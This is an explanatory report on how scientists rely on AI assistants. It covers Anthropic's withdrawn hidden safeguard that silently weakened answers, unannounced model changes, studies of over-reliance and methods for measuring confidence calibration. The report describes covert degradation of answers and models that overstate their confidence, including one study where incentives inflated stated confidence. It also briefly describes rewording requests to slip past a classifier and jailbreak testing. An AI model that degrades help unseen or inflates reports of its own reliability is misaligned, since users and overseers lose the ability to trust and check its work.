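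AI researchers objected within hours, and Goldman (2026) collected their reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it "appalling" to lose access in an underhand way to the best models for his work. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's own effort to build an AI scientist, complained that the policy would also hold back people who develop AI for cancer or Alzheimer's research. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

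Anthropic reversed the policy within about two days. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the company's statement, in which it apologised and called the hidden safeguards "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice every time, as they already did in biology and cybersecurity. The changelog of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the replacement on 11 June. Anthropic revised the description of the safeguard throughout the document, removing the passage that caused the dispute. The current version does report that early prototypes of the hidden safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures, so a safeguard of this kind can introduce errors as well as leave out the most useful advice.

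An Anthropic spokesperson told Goldman at the time that the reversal might lead to more false positives for users while the company refined the new classifiers.

### The argument for hiding a safeguard

Anthropic's reasoning, as it appears in the original system card and the June statement, had four premises:

1. A provider should limit some kinds of help.
2. People can probe a safeguard more easily if they can see when it triggers, so a visible safeguard has to be more robust.
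3. A hidden safeguard can be narrower and will catch fewer harmless requests by mistake.
4. Making a visible safeguard robust takes time, and Anthropic wanted to release the model quickly.

Anthropic wanted to limit help with AI development because it feared speeding up other developers, who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker protections. It admitted it was unsure how severe this risk was. Critics suspected a commercial motive. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group fast.ai, wrote that Anthropic was letting itself use its top model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. Lambert argued in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that the measure looked far more like a way to protect Anthropic's competitive position. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card on the forum LessWrong, considers a commercial motive legitimate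 in itself. This dispute is about whether to limit the help at all. Anthropic could have done so openly, and Lambert asked why it hadn't simply used a classifier, as it did in the other areas.

Disclosing a safeguard does make it easier to probe. Suppose a competitor wants help with an AI chip. If a notice appears whenever the classifier flags a request, he can reword the request until the notice stops appearing. Without a notice, he has to judge from each answer whether he got past the safeguard. But a well-funded competitor can do that, for example by running the code or comparing the answers with another model's. A scientist who suspects nothing won't make these checks, so a hidden safeguard may work best against people who weren't trying to get around it.

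Visible safeguards can also be fairly robust. Anthropic used them for cybersecurity and biology, where it expected determined attackers. Participants in an external bug bounty found no universal jailbreak (a method that makes the model behave as if it had no safeguards) in more than 1,000 hours of testing. However, the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

Anthropic had good reason to expect fewer false positives from a hidden safeguard. A visible safeguard has to block some harmless requests near the boundary, or else a little rewording will get a harmful request through. But the harm done by each false positive also matters. A scientist who gets a visible fallback by mistake knows that her answer is weaker and can switch to another tool. If the safeguard is hidden, she gets a bad result with no label, so she has no reason to switch and can't report the mistake.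 The provider may then never learn that its classifier is flagging the wrong people.

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* judges that a visible safeguard would be less disruptive than a hidden one, even if it triggered ten times as often. That is right if a hidden mistake does more than ten times as much harm as a visible one. In research it often would, because a visible fallback might delay work by a few minutes, while an unmarked bad answer could lead a laboratory to pursue the wrong idea for weeks.

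A hidden safeguard also makes people doubt answers it did not weaken. Suppose 10% of ordinary answers are bad, and all weakened answers are. For a typical user, with 0.03% of requests affected, the safeguard accounts for about 0.3% of the bad answers. At an organisation where it weakens 30% of answers, it accounts for 81% of the bad ones. A machine learning researcher who gets a strange answer cannot tell which figure is closer to her own case. With visible fallback, she can infer from the absence of a notice that the full model answered, provided that she trusts the company to send notices every time.

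The wish for a quick release is not enough to justify hiding a safeguard either. Under the same time pressure in biology, Anthropic launched with a very broad visible safeguard and narrowed it later. Biologists had more false positives as a result, but they knew about each one.

A better defence of Anthropic, which also appears in the LessWrong review, is that all AI companies suppress some outputs in ways users can't see, mostly through training. This makes it hard to distinguish sharply between a hidden safeguard and an ordinary model. In practice, though, limits that come from training stay the same until the model changes, so outsiders can measure them and publish the result, whereas a provider can change a runtime safeguard at any time without releasing anything new.

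### Visible fallback in practice

Whether a scientist sees the notice depends on the product. According to Anthropic, its own apps tell the user which model handled the request. For software that reaches Fable 5 through the API, the default is to block the request and return a category of reason, with no automatic fallback. If developers switch on automatic fallback, the API records any fallback in the data returned with the answer. If a research tool from another company doesn't pass this notice on, the scientist gets an unmarked answer from a weaker model.

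A fallback can affect a whole analysis. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of coding tasks, 20.9% of Fable 5's trials triggered a safeguard, and Opus 4.8 did the rest of the task:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 88.0% |
| Claude Fable 5, with fallbacks | 84.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 82.7% |

If the safeguards explain the whole 3.7-point difference between Mythos 5 and Fable 5, they lowered the score in the affected trials by about 18 points (3.7 ÷ 0.209). That is over three times the average gap between Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8. The flagged tasks may have been the ones where the stronger model helps most, or changing models halfway through a task may itself lower the score. With only 89 tasks, chance may also have contributed. A scientist who sees a notice in the middle of a long run should at least check everything that came after it.

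Biologists had the most fallbacks. Anthropic has since acknowledged that it intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that harmless requests triggered the safeguards and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a narrower classifier on 7 August. The company had rewritten its rules for what content to block, with advice from internal and external experts, and retrained the classifier on new data based on those rules. In its own testing, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. The change mostly benefited everyday health questions, education and clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic said Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for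 professional biology research or drug development.

The 85% figure may therefore be a poor measure of what working biologists gained. Suppose 80 of every 100 fallbacks came from health questions and 20 from research. If the new classifier lets through all 80 health questions and 5 of the research requests, fallbacks drop by 85%, but researchers see a drop of only 25%. The figure also counts correct and mistaken fallbacks together, so it doesn't show how many of the remaining ones are mistakes.

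Later versions have kept the biology safeguards. IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, describes biology access on Fable 5.1, the September model, as a routing decision that Anthropic discloses and users can appeal. In its November announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic invites organisations in biomedical research to apply for Mythos 5.2. A laboratory that keeps seeing fallback notices knows it has a reason to apply, which it would not learn from a hidden safeguard.

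### Unannounced changes

A model's answers can also get worse when the provider isn't trying to limit anyone, for example because of a model update, a server fault, or a misrouted request.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. The company withdrew the update within days. In its post-mortem, OpenAI admitted that it hadn't announced the update beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle. Some of its testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but the formal evaluations looked good. A scientist who asked ChatGPT before the withdrawal whether her data supported her hypothesis may have got a more agreeable answer than she would have a week earlier.

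Anthropic published a post-mortem that September on three faults that had lowered the quality of Claude's answers since August. One of them sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers meant for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of the model's requests at first, but a routine adjustment to the servers raised this to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people using Claude Code in that period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. Anthropic's evaluations missed the problem, and complaints were hard to interpret because the three faults affected different users in different ways.

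Goldman recalls another wave of complaints in early 2026, after Anthropic quietly changed Claude Code. In its April post-mortem, the company traced the problems to three changes: it had lowered the default amount of reasoning, a bug had discarded the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, and a new instruction to write less had made the coding worse. The underlying model stayed the same, so a scientist who had recorded its name would have had no sign of the changes.

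This is a problem for reproducibility, because a methods section usually identifies an AI system by its name. Fable 5 kept its name through several changes. Anthropic launched it with a hidden safeguard and withdrew it on 12 June under a US export-control directive. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that it returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the jailbreak that prompted the directive. The biology classifier changed in August. The fallback model is the most recent Opus model, so it changed from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 that summer. Two laboratories could both report using "Claude Fable 5" and have had different models answer the same question.

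IntuitionLabs advises research teams to request an exact model version, log which model answered each call, and treat single-run results as provisional. Requesting an exact version protects against silent updates, and the log reveals fallbacks to another model. Neither measure would have caught the misrouted requests of 2025, which went to the right model on the wrong servers. A laboratory would have to rerun a fixed set of test questions periodically to detect that kind of error.

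The order of the work also matters. Suppose a researcher has an assistant read 10,000 abstracts, oldest first, and mark those that report a null result. Halfway through, the provider changes something, and the share marked rises from 20% to 25%. It will look as though scientists began publishing more null results. If she shuffles the abstracts first, the change affects old and new papers alike and doesn't create a false trend.

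## Over-reliance: how scientists check AI output

Precautions such as shuffling the abstracts help only if the scientist takes them. Each time an assistant gives her a result, she accepts it or rejects it, and she can be wrong either way:

| | She accepts it | She rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **The result is right** | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| **The result is wrong** | Over-reliance | Appropriate rejection |

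Over-reliance means accepting AI output that is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting output that is right. To measure either, a researcher needs to know which results were right, because the acceptance rate alone doesn't show whether a scientist rejected the wrong ones. Suppose 95 of an assistant's 100 results are right and a biologist accepts 95 of the 100. She may have rejected exactly the five errors, or she may have rejected five results at random, in which case she probably accepted at least four of the errors.

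Reliance also differs from trust, because reliance is a behaviour and trust is an attitude. A scientist can distrust a tool and still use its answer because a deadline is close. The two are related, though. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes a survey of 319 knowledge workers. Those who trusted AI more reported putting less critical thought into its output, while those with more confidence in their own abilities reported evaluating it more actively. The survey can't show whether the more trusting workers accepted more errors, because nobody knew which of their AI answers were wrong.

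### When it makes sense not to check

Accepting a result without checking it is sometimes the sensible choice. A check is worth making if

p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the result is wrong, d is the chance that the check would find the error, L is the cost of acting on a wrong result, and c is the cost of the check. Suppose a tool is right 95% of the time, a wrong answer would waste ten hours, and a perfect check takes one hour. Checking saves half an hour on average (0.05 × 1 × 10) and costs a full one, so the biologist should accept the answer.

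Now suppose a conclusion depends on 20 such answers, and a mistake in any of them would waste 100 hours of laboratory work. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 answers are right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. Without checks, she can expect to lose about 64 hours. Perfect checks of all 20 would take 20 hours, so skipping checks no longer makes sense, although it did for one answer.

If a scientist relies on 20 answers from an assistant, each with a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 20 are right is about 36% if the errors are independent and 95% if they always occur together. Real projects probably fall somewhere in between, because errors often have a common cause, such as a column that the assistant misread at the start. The scientist may be able to test the final conclusion by a different method, which could take less work than checking each answer separately.

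### How often users question an answer

The largest study of what scientists do with AI answers comes from OpenAI, the company that sells ChatGPT. Liao and two colleagues analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists who used ChatGPT through a company programme for academic researchers. All three work for OpenAI, one as a paid contractor. They found that scientists followed up on about a third of requests, and presented this as a sign that scientists remain involved in the work.

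A follow-up is a message that asks ChatGPT to clarify, check or revise its output, so the measure covers much more than checking for errors. For example, "Make this paragraph shorter" counts as a follow-up. The rate was highest for writing and communication, at 38%, compared with 34% for both research software and the analysis of evidence and theory. The measure also excludes checks such as running the code on a small example or opening the cited paper, which are better than asking the model whether it is sure. It can't show over-reliance either, because the study didn't establish which answers were right.

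Within the same kind of task, scientists followed up more often on requests that called for more expertise, which suggests that the follow-ups weren't random. Scientists may have been more careful where mistakes were more likely, or the first answers may have been worse.

许 (2026), in *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI*, reports two further criticisms from outside researchers. To protect privacy, the OpenAI team used software to classify the messages and did not read them, so no person could confirm the categories were right. The participants had also chosen to join an AI programme, and scientists with less interest in AI may behave differently.

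*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) studied the general public and used a narrower measure. It examined 368,644 exchanges in which a chatbot made a checkable claim or recommendation and the user replied. In 28.7% of them, the user asked for support ("What is your source?") or disputed the answer. The real rate of acceptance was probably higher than the remaining 71.3% suggests, because the data excluded anyone who took the answer and left the conversation. However, some users who seemed to accept an answer may have checked it elsewhere.

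In the most sceptical tenth of conversations with at least five such exchanges, users questioned about 71% of answers or more. These conversations made up 14% of those that began with a request for technical help, but only 5.2% of those that began with writing, the lowest share. Yet writing had the most follow-ups in the OpenAI study. Although the two studies had different users, this contrast makes it likely that many of the scientists' follow-ups on writing were requests for a better draft.

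Scientists report spending a lot of time checking AI output. In the OpenAI survey, 45.4% named the time needed to check and correct output as a difficulty, making it the most common one. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a similar result from Google's survey, in which 46% of scientists whose work AI speeds up spend over a quarter of the time saved on checking its output. Ai2 interviewed 17 scientists for *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, and several said they compare AI answers with the original publications. They also wanted to know which sources an agent had left out and whether it had followed the requested method, neither of which they could learn by comparing an answer with its sources.

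### Experiments in which the AI is wrong

Over-reliance is easiest to measure if researchers plant errors in the AI's output and see who accepts them. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues did this in 2023 with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating of how suspicious it looked, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were less affected, but their rate still fell from 82% to 46%.

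Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a comparable experiment with 758 business consultants, in which nothing in the AI tool's output indicated whether a task was within the model's ability. On tasks within its ability, consultants with AI completed 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced work of about 30% higher quality. On a task of similar difficulty just outside its ability, they were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than consultants without AI.

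Checking AI output is harder for data analysts than for radiologists, because an error may be in the code, the data or the interpretation. In a 2024 study, Ken Gu and colleagues watched 22 analysts decide whether AI-generated analyses were correct. Many started with the assistant's explanation of its procedure, then looked at the data to confirm it. Analysts who work in that order can miss mistakes that sound reasonable when described, such as the inclusion rule that dropped 184 eyes from the macular degeneration study. Gu's study was qualitative, so it doesn't give a rate of missed errors.

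None of these experiments tested a current research assistant on a scientist's own data. A scientist may be more careful with her own work than a participant in an experiment, or less careful if the assistant's answer is the one she hoped for.

### How many errors reviewers find

Peer review offers another estimate of what a careful expert can catch. In three controlled trials that Gusev and Bernal Neira cite, researchers inserted errors into a manuscript and sent it to reviewers:

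| Reviewers | Inserted in the manuscript | Found on average |
|---|---|---|
| 221 | 8 weaknesses | 2 (25%) |
| 203 | 10 major errors | About a third |
| 522 | 9 major errors | 2.6 (29%) |

In the first trial, 16% of the reviewers found none of the weaknesses. A group that didn't know it was in a study did about as well as the others. In the second trial, 68% of reviewers failed to notice that the results didn't support the conclusions.

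The third trial, reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), randomly assigned 607 reviewers for the medical journal *BMJ* to short training courses or a comparison group. The training brought only modest gains. A review of ten studies by Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

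These figures change the result for the 20 answers. If the biologist finds and fixes only 30% of the errors instead of all of them, each answer's chance of being wrong falls from 5% to 3.5%, and the chance of at least one error falls from 64% to 51%. She then expects to lose 51 hours to errors and spends 20 hours checking, for a total of 71 hours, compared with 64 hours if she doesn't check at all.

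She can probably do better than the reviewers, who had only the manuscript. She has the code and the data, so she can count the rows at each step or run the analysis on invented data with a known answer. Three hours on one such test may be more useful than an hour on each of 20 summaries.

She could also ask another AI system to check. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite an audit of 340 statistical claims in which an agent and human auditors agreed on 86%, and a third check of the disagreements found mistakes on both sides. In another study, agents reviewing 72 student research projects reliably caught problems in code and data but missed problems of interpretation and context. This suggests she should have an agent examine the code and spend her own time on whether the method suits the question. Additional AI checkers help less than their number suggests because they tend to make the same mistakes,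 and one panel of nine AI judges was worth only about two independent votes.

### Why people accept wrong answers

Fluency partly explains why scientists over-rely on AI output. In a 1999 experiment, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against the background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true slightly more often. Language models write fluently even when they are wrong, so users don't get the warning that a colleague's hesitation would give them.

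Samia Kabir and colleagues saw something similar with programmers in 2024. They found incorrect information in 52% of ChatGPT's answers to 517 programming questions. In a small user study, participants still preferred ChatGPT's answer to the human one 35% of the time, citing its thoroughness and polished language, and they overlooked its errors 39% of the time. The models have improved greatly since then. The study also didn't vary style separately from content, so it can't show how many errors people missed because of the style.

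Length has a similar effect. Koch describes experiments by Mark Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants, in which longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A biologist who asks an assistant to explain a surprising result in more detail may therefore trust the explanation more without being better able to judge whether it is right.

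Citations can reassure people who never open them. In 2025, Yifan Ding and colleagues gave people chatbot answers with zero, one or five citations. People trusted the answers with citations more, even when the citations were random. Those who checked the citations trusted the answers less. Wording alone may have some of the same effect. Biswas and Lin found language that invoked research, experts or another authority in 31.9% of answers, but a web address in only 1.33%. Their detector wasn't very accurate, and the first figure is closer to 21% after correcting for false positives.

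In those real conversations, however, users questioned answers with links more often. When an answer had links, users were about 1.7 times as likely to ask for support and 1.9 times as likely to dispute it, relative to accepting it. Links may be more common on disputed topics or in answers to sceptical users, so this result doesn't contradict the experiment.

Even a suspicious user may decide that checking isn't worth the effort. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in 2023 with 731 people who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Over-reliance depended on how hard the maze was, how hard the AI's explanation was to follow and how much money a correct answer earned. An explanation reduced over-reliance when it made checking much easier than solving the maze alone. This supports the earlier case for placing a quoted passage beside each citation.

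A tool can also make people think before they see its answer. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared several such designs with 199 participants, including one that asked for the participant's own decision first. The designs reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did, but participants rated the most effective ones worst. A company that chooses features by user satisfaction would probably drop those designs.

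### Rejecting correct answers

Under-reliance is harder to see than over-reliance because missed discoveries don't lead to retractions. But if the biologist rejects 20 correct results and spends three hours redoing each one, she loses 60 hours. She loses more if she replaces a correct result with a wrong one of her own.

Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues found this kind of error among radiologists in 2023. Their AI system was more accurate than most of the radiologists in the experiment, yet seeing its predictions did not improve the radiologists' diagnoses on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image. Because radiologists can neglect good suggestions as well as follow bad ones, a general instruction to trust AI less would make some of their errors worse.

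In an experiment with 249 people that Koch cites, those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice they should have accepted. Outdated experience can have the same effect. One of Vasu and colleagues' interviewees gave up searching for papers with AI because it invented references. The newest models rarely do this, so scientists who gave up for that reason should test a current tool.

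### Illusions of understanding

The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued in *Nature* in 2024 that a scientist can check every answer and still misjudge how much she has learned. They began by explaining that AI appeals to scientists because it promises to make up for their limited time and attention and for their biases. Liao and colleagues found support for the point about time, since 52% of the reasons scientists gave for expecting AI to speed up discovery were about finishing research tasks faster.

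The next premise is that people with easy access to knowledge tend to mistake it for their own. In 2015, Matthew Fisher and colleagues found that people who had just searched the internet for explanations rated themselves as better able to explain unrelated subjects. Koch describes a similar result from two experiments in which people used AI on logical reasoning problems. In the first, with 246 people, those who used a language model scored about three points above the norm but overestimated their scores by about four. The participants weren't scientists, and misjudging a test score is a less serious error than misunderstanding a field.

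Messeri and Crockett concluded that scientists who use AI are open to three illusions. The biologist may think she understands how a gene causes scarring just because she has read a clear explanation. She may think she has considered every plausible hypothesis, when she has considered only those her tools can test. And she may think the analysis is neutral, although the assistant made choices that another analyst would dispute. This last mistake could easily happen, since reviewers in the forking-paths experiment approved most of the analyses on both sides.

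Scientists have always depended on things they don't fully understand. Few biologists could build a DNA sequencer or derive the statistical test they use, and science works because other people can. That is a good reason to rely on instruments that specialists have tested and that behave the same way every time, but a weaker reason to rely on an AI assistant, which may choose a different method the next time someone asks the same question.

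If most scientists use the same few tools, they may drift towards the questions and methods that suit those tools, and the illusions would keep them from noticing. Gusev and Bernal Neira cite a study of 41 million papers that links AI use to more papers and citations, but also to narrower topics and less follow-on engagement between researchers. AI may not be the cause, since scientists may have adopted it first in fields that already had large datasets and well-defined problems. Some scientists expect the opposite. In the OpenAI survey, 14% of the reasons were about exploring a wider range of questions. According to 许, Chris Liao told *Nature* that nobody yet knows how many AI-generated ideas end up in published papers.

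Koch also cites a field experiment in which 994 students practised mathematics with AI tutors. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than the control group during practice, but 17% worse once they lost access to it. A tutor designed to make students reason for themselves avoided much of the harm. An early-career biologist told Ai2 that they deliberately limit their AI use while learning skills they will pass on to future students. Limiting use means giving up some correct answers now, but a scientist who has never done an analysis will struggle to tell when an assistant has done it badly.

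## Confidence: calibration and how it is displayed

An assistant can help a scientist decide what to check by attaching a confidence figure, such as "90% confident", to each result. The figure's usefulness depends on two properties, and a tool can have either one without the other. Calibration is how closely the stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. Discrimination is how much higher the confidence is on right answers than on wrong ones.

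### Calibration, discrimination and how to score them

A tool is perfectly calibrated if

P(right | confidence = p) = p

for every confidence level p that it uses. Of the answers it gives at 60%, for example, 60% should be right.

Suppose an assistant gives the biologist 100 answers at 90% confidence, and 70 of them are right. Its confidence is 20 percentage points too high. Expected calibration error (ECE) extends this comparison to tools that use many confidence levels. It sorts the answers into bands, such as 80–89% and 90–100%, and averages the gaps:

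ECE = sum over all bands of (n ÷ N) × |share right − average confidence|

Here n is the number of answers in the band and N is the total number of answers. All 100 answers fall in one band, so the ECE is 0.20.

The Brier score needs no bands. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

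Each right answer contributes (0.9 − 1)², or 0.01, and each wrong one contributes (0.9 − 0)², or 0.81. The score is (70 × 0.01 + 30 × 0.81) ÷ 100 = 0.25. Lower is better for both measures.

Suppose a second assistant also gets 70 of 100 answers right but gives every answer a confidence of 70%. It is perfectly calibrated, with an ECE of 0. But if the biologist has time to check only 40 answers, the confidence scores don't help her choose which ones, and 40 random checks would find only about 12 of the 30 errors. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about any tool whose confidence never changes.

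The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The table adds two more assistants that get 70 of 100 answers right:

| Confidence given | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
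|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every answer | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% on every answer | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 90% on 60 answers (54 right), 40% on 40 answers (16 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.79 |
| 99% on the same 60 answers, 95% on the same 40 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.79 |

With the assistant that reports either 90% or 40% confidence, the biologist can find 24 of the 30 errors by checking the 40 answers marked 40%. The assistant that reports either 99% or 95% has the worst Brier score in the table, but she would find the same 24 errors by checking the 40 answers marked 95%.

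Poor calibration is also easier to repair. A developer with a record of which past answers were right can, for example, relabel 99% as 90% and 95% as 40%. Relabelling can't help a tool that gives every answer the same figure. Calibration still matters for deciding whether to check an answer at all, because a scientist needs to know the real chance of an error to weigh the effort of checking against the harm an error would do.

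The Brier score reflects both properties, so it can also serve as a training reward, but a bad score doesn't show which property is poor. ECE depends on the number and width of the bands, and Lin and colleagues warn that this choice can change which method scores best.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

Token probabilities provide a confidence estimate with the least extra computation. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each possible next token. A developer can combine these probabilities into a score for the whole answer, but the score partly measures wording. Lin and colleagues give the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", which mean the same thing. A model can split its probability among such phrasings, which lowers the score of each one. In data analysis, the score can be too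 high. Code that deletes every row with a missing value is so common that a model may give it a probability near 1, whether or not deletion suits the data.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) measured how misleading these probabilities can be. GPT-4.1 had to pick puzzle pieces that a person described. Its token probabilities implied an average confidence of 97%, but it picked the right piece only 53% of the time. When the researchers asked it separately how likely each piece was, its average confidence in its choice was 55%, and the ECE fell from 0.44 to 0.15. The AUROC was about 0.65 with both methods, so the better-calibrated scores were hardly more useful for telling right choices from wrong ones.

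A model can state how confident it is even when its provider doesn't release token probabilities, but the stated confidence is usually too high, especially when the model is judging its own work. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared models' confidence in answers attributed to the model and in answers attributed to the user. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the answers were attributed to the user and as high as 60% when they were attributed to the model.

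*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that an agent that has already committed to an action tends to justify it. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) report results consistent with this in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*. Some of their agents predicted a 77% chance of success but succeeded 22% of the time. Estimates made before the work used less information than reviews made afterwards but tended to distinguish successes from failures better, though the difference wasn't always significant. Telling the model to look for bugs gave the best calibration. A developer would therefore probably get a better confidence estimate by separately asking the model to find errors than by adding "How sure are you?" to the end of an analysis.

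Incentives can make stated confidence less reliable. *The Confidence Game* (2026) asked a model how confident it was in its answers to multiple-choice mathematics questions, first directly and then within a game about delegating work to it. In the game, the model's overconfidence rose from about 10 to 19 percentage points, and the difference between its average confidence on right and wrong answers fell from 28.5 points to 13.9. Of the answers it gave with at least 90% confidence, 87% were right outside the game and 74% within it, and a scientist who saw only the stated confidence would have had no sign of this difference.

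The third source is agreement across repeated runs. In *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's Codex answer a yes-or-no research question about each of 11 datasets, on a scale from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes). They ran each analysis 100 times with small changes that shouldn't affect the conclusion, such as adding irrelevant columns to the data or a leading remark to the question. They then repeated the runs on data shuffled to remove any real relationship. They counted a yes as well supported only if the average answer was reliably above 50 and the answers differed clearly from those on shuffled data.

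Five of the 11 datasets passed both tests, although a single run could produce a yes for any of them. For the dataset on California schools, the average answer of 55.8 leaned towards yes, but the answers overlapped too much with those on shuffled data to count as support.

Rewolinski and colleagues also had a second agent read each analysis and predict how many of 100 reruns would give a more positive answer. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.34 with the actual results (1 means perfect agreement in ranking and 0 means none), and only 0.18 on shuffled data. These predictions were therefore a poor substitute for rerunning the analysis.

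One of the small changes swapped the names of columns while leaving their contents in place. This may have been unfair, since it could mislead a careful human analyst too. Repeated runs also can't reveal an error that they all share, as the macular degeneration study showed.

### Confidence in a long analysis

An agent may make dozens of choices before it reaches a result. Even if its confidence in each choice is perfectly calibrated, multiplying those figures can give the wrong confidence in the result, because the choices may depend on one another. Lin and colleagues give an example with two steps that each succeed half the time, where the agent correctly gives each a confidence of 50%. Multiplying gives 25%. But if both steps depend on whether the agent read the same column correctly, they succeed or fail together, and the real chance that both succeed is 50%. If the second step succeeds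 only when the first fails, the real chance is zero.

The example assumes that a failed step ruins the run. A real agent may notice and fix a mistake, so a low figure halfway through doesn't mean the final result will be wrong.

High confidence halfway through a task isn't reassuring either. *Last Step Matters* (2026) asked agents for their confidence throughout long tasks. At the halfway point they gave an average of 77%, but only 31% of the runs succeeded. By the end the average had fallen to 65%, which was closer to the success rate but still far too high. The ECE was 0.46 halfway and 0.34 at the end. Both values equal the gap between average confidence and the success rate, so the agents were not underconfident in any confidence band.

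In tests of four models on tasks of up to 50 steps, Lin and colleagues found that the agent's stated confidence didn't consistently beat a prediction based only on how many steps it had taken. They also found overconfidence that appeared only late in a run and didn't show up in an average over all stages. A developer who wants to report confidence during a long analysis therefore has to measure calibration separately at each stage.

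### Measurements on scientific work

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, compared a model's confidence with its results on open research problems. In August 2026 they asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model gave each conjecture a probability of success and then tried to prove or disprove it. The researchers excluded 13 because mathematicians had already solved them or the statement was faulty. The model expected to settle about 54 of the remaining 87 and settled nine.

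The model's average confidence was 62%, but its success rate was 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by giving every problem a 50% chance. Its confidence ratings still helped to rank the problems, with an AUROC of 0.71. The model settled 4 of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher (24%) and 5 of the other 70 (7%), so a mathematician with limited computing time would have done better to start with the 17.

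The way the model chose the problems probably made it look more overconfident than it is, because a list of problems that a model thinks it can solve will include many whose difficulty it has underestimated. The AUROC is also uncertain because it rests on nine successes, some of which used related proofs.

Confidence can be much more accurate on easier work. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave models a quiz on reading charts and tables. The table compares three of those models with the results on harder tasks:

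| Task | Average stated confidence | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Chart quiz, GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 97% |
| Chart quiz, Claude Fable 5 | 89% | 97% |
| Chart quiz, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | 84% |
| Long agent tasks, at the end | 65% | 31% |
| Open conjectures, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | 62% | 10% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave almost the same average confidence, but Gemini made over five times as many mistakes. A stated confidence of 98% therefore corresponds to different error rates in different models, and a scientist who changes tools can't interpret the new one's confidence by what she learned from the old one.

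Sánchez also had six models search a folder of invented financial documents, a task similar to a literature search. Accuracy was between 83% and 89% when the folder held only relevant documents, and between 67% and 81% when it also held irrelevant ones. He reports that the models expressed the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. Sánchez works for a company, Toryx. A review of the automatic grader showed that several of the paper's conclusions depended on how the grader scored the answers, so small differences between the models mean little.

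The results on biological images are worse. *VIALS* (2026), a benchmark on interpreting life-science images, had models rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Even the best model was right on only 30% of the answers it rated 4 or 5. These ratings aren't probabilities, so they can't give an exact calibration error, but few biologists would expect answers rated 4 or 5 to be wrong 70% of the time.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated. Larger models and longer reasoning generally improved calibration, although some newer models did worse than older ones. Two models had better Brier scores than the human tester, but the comparison was with only one person.

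### What a display has to achieve

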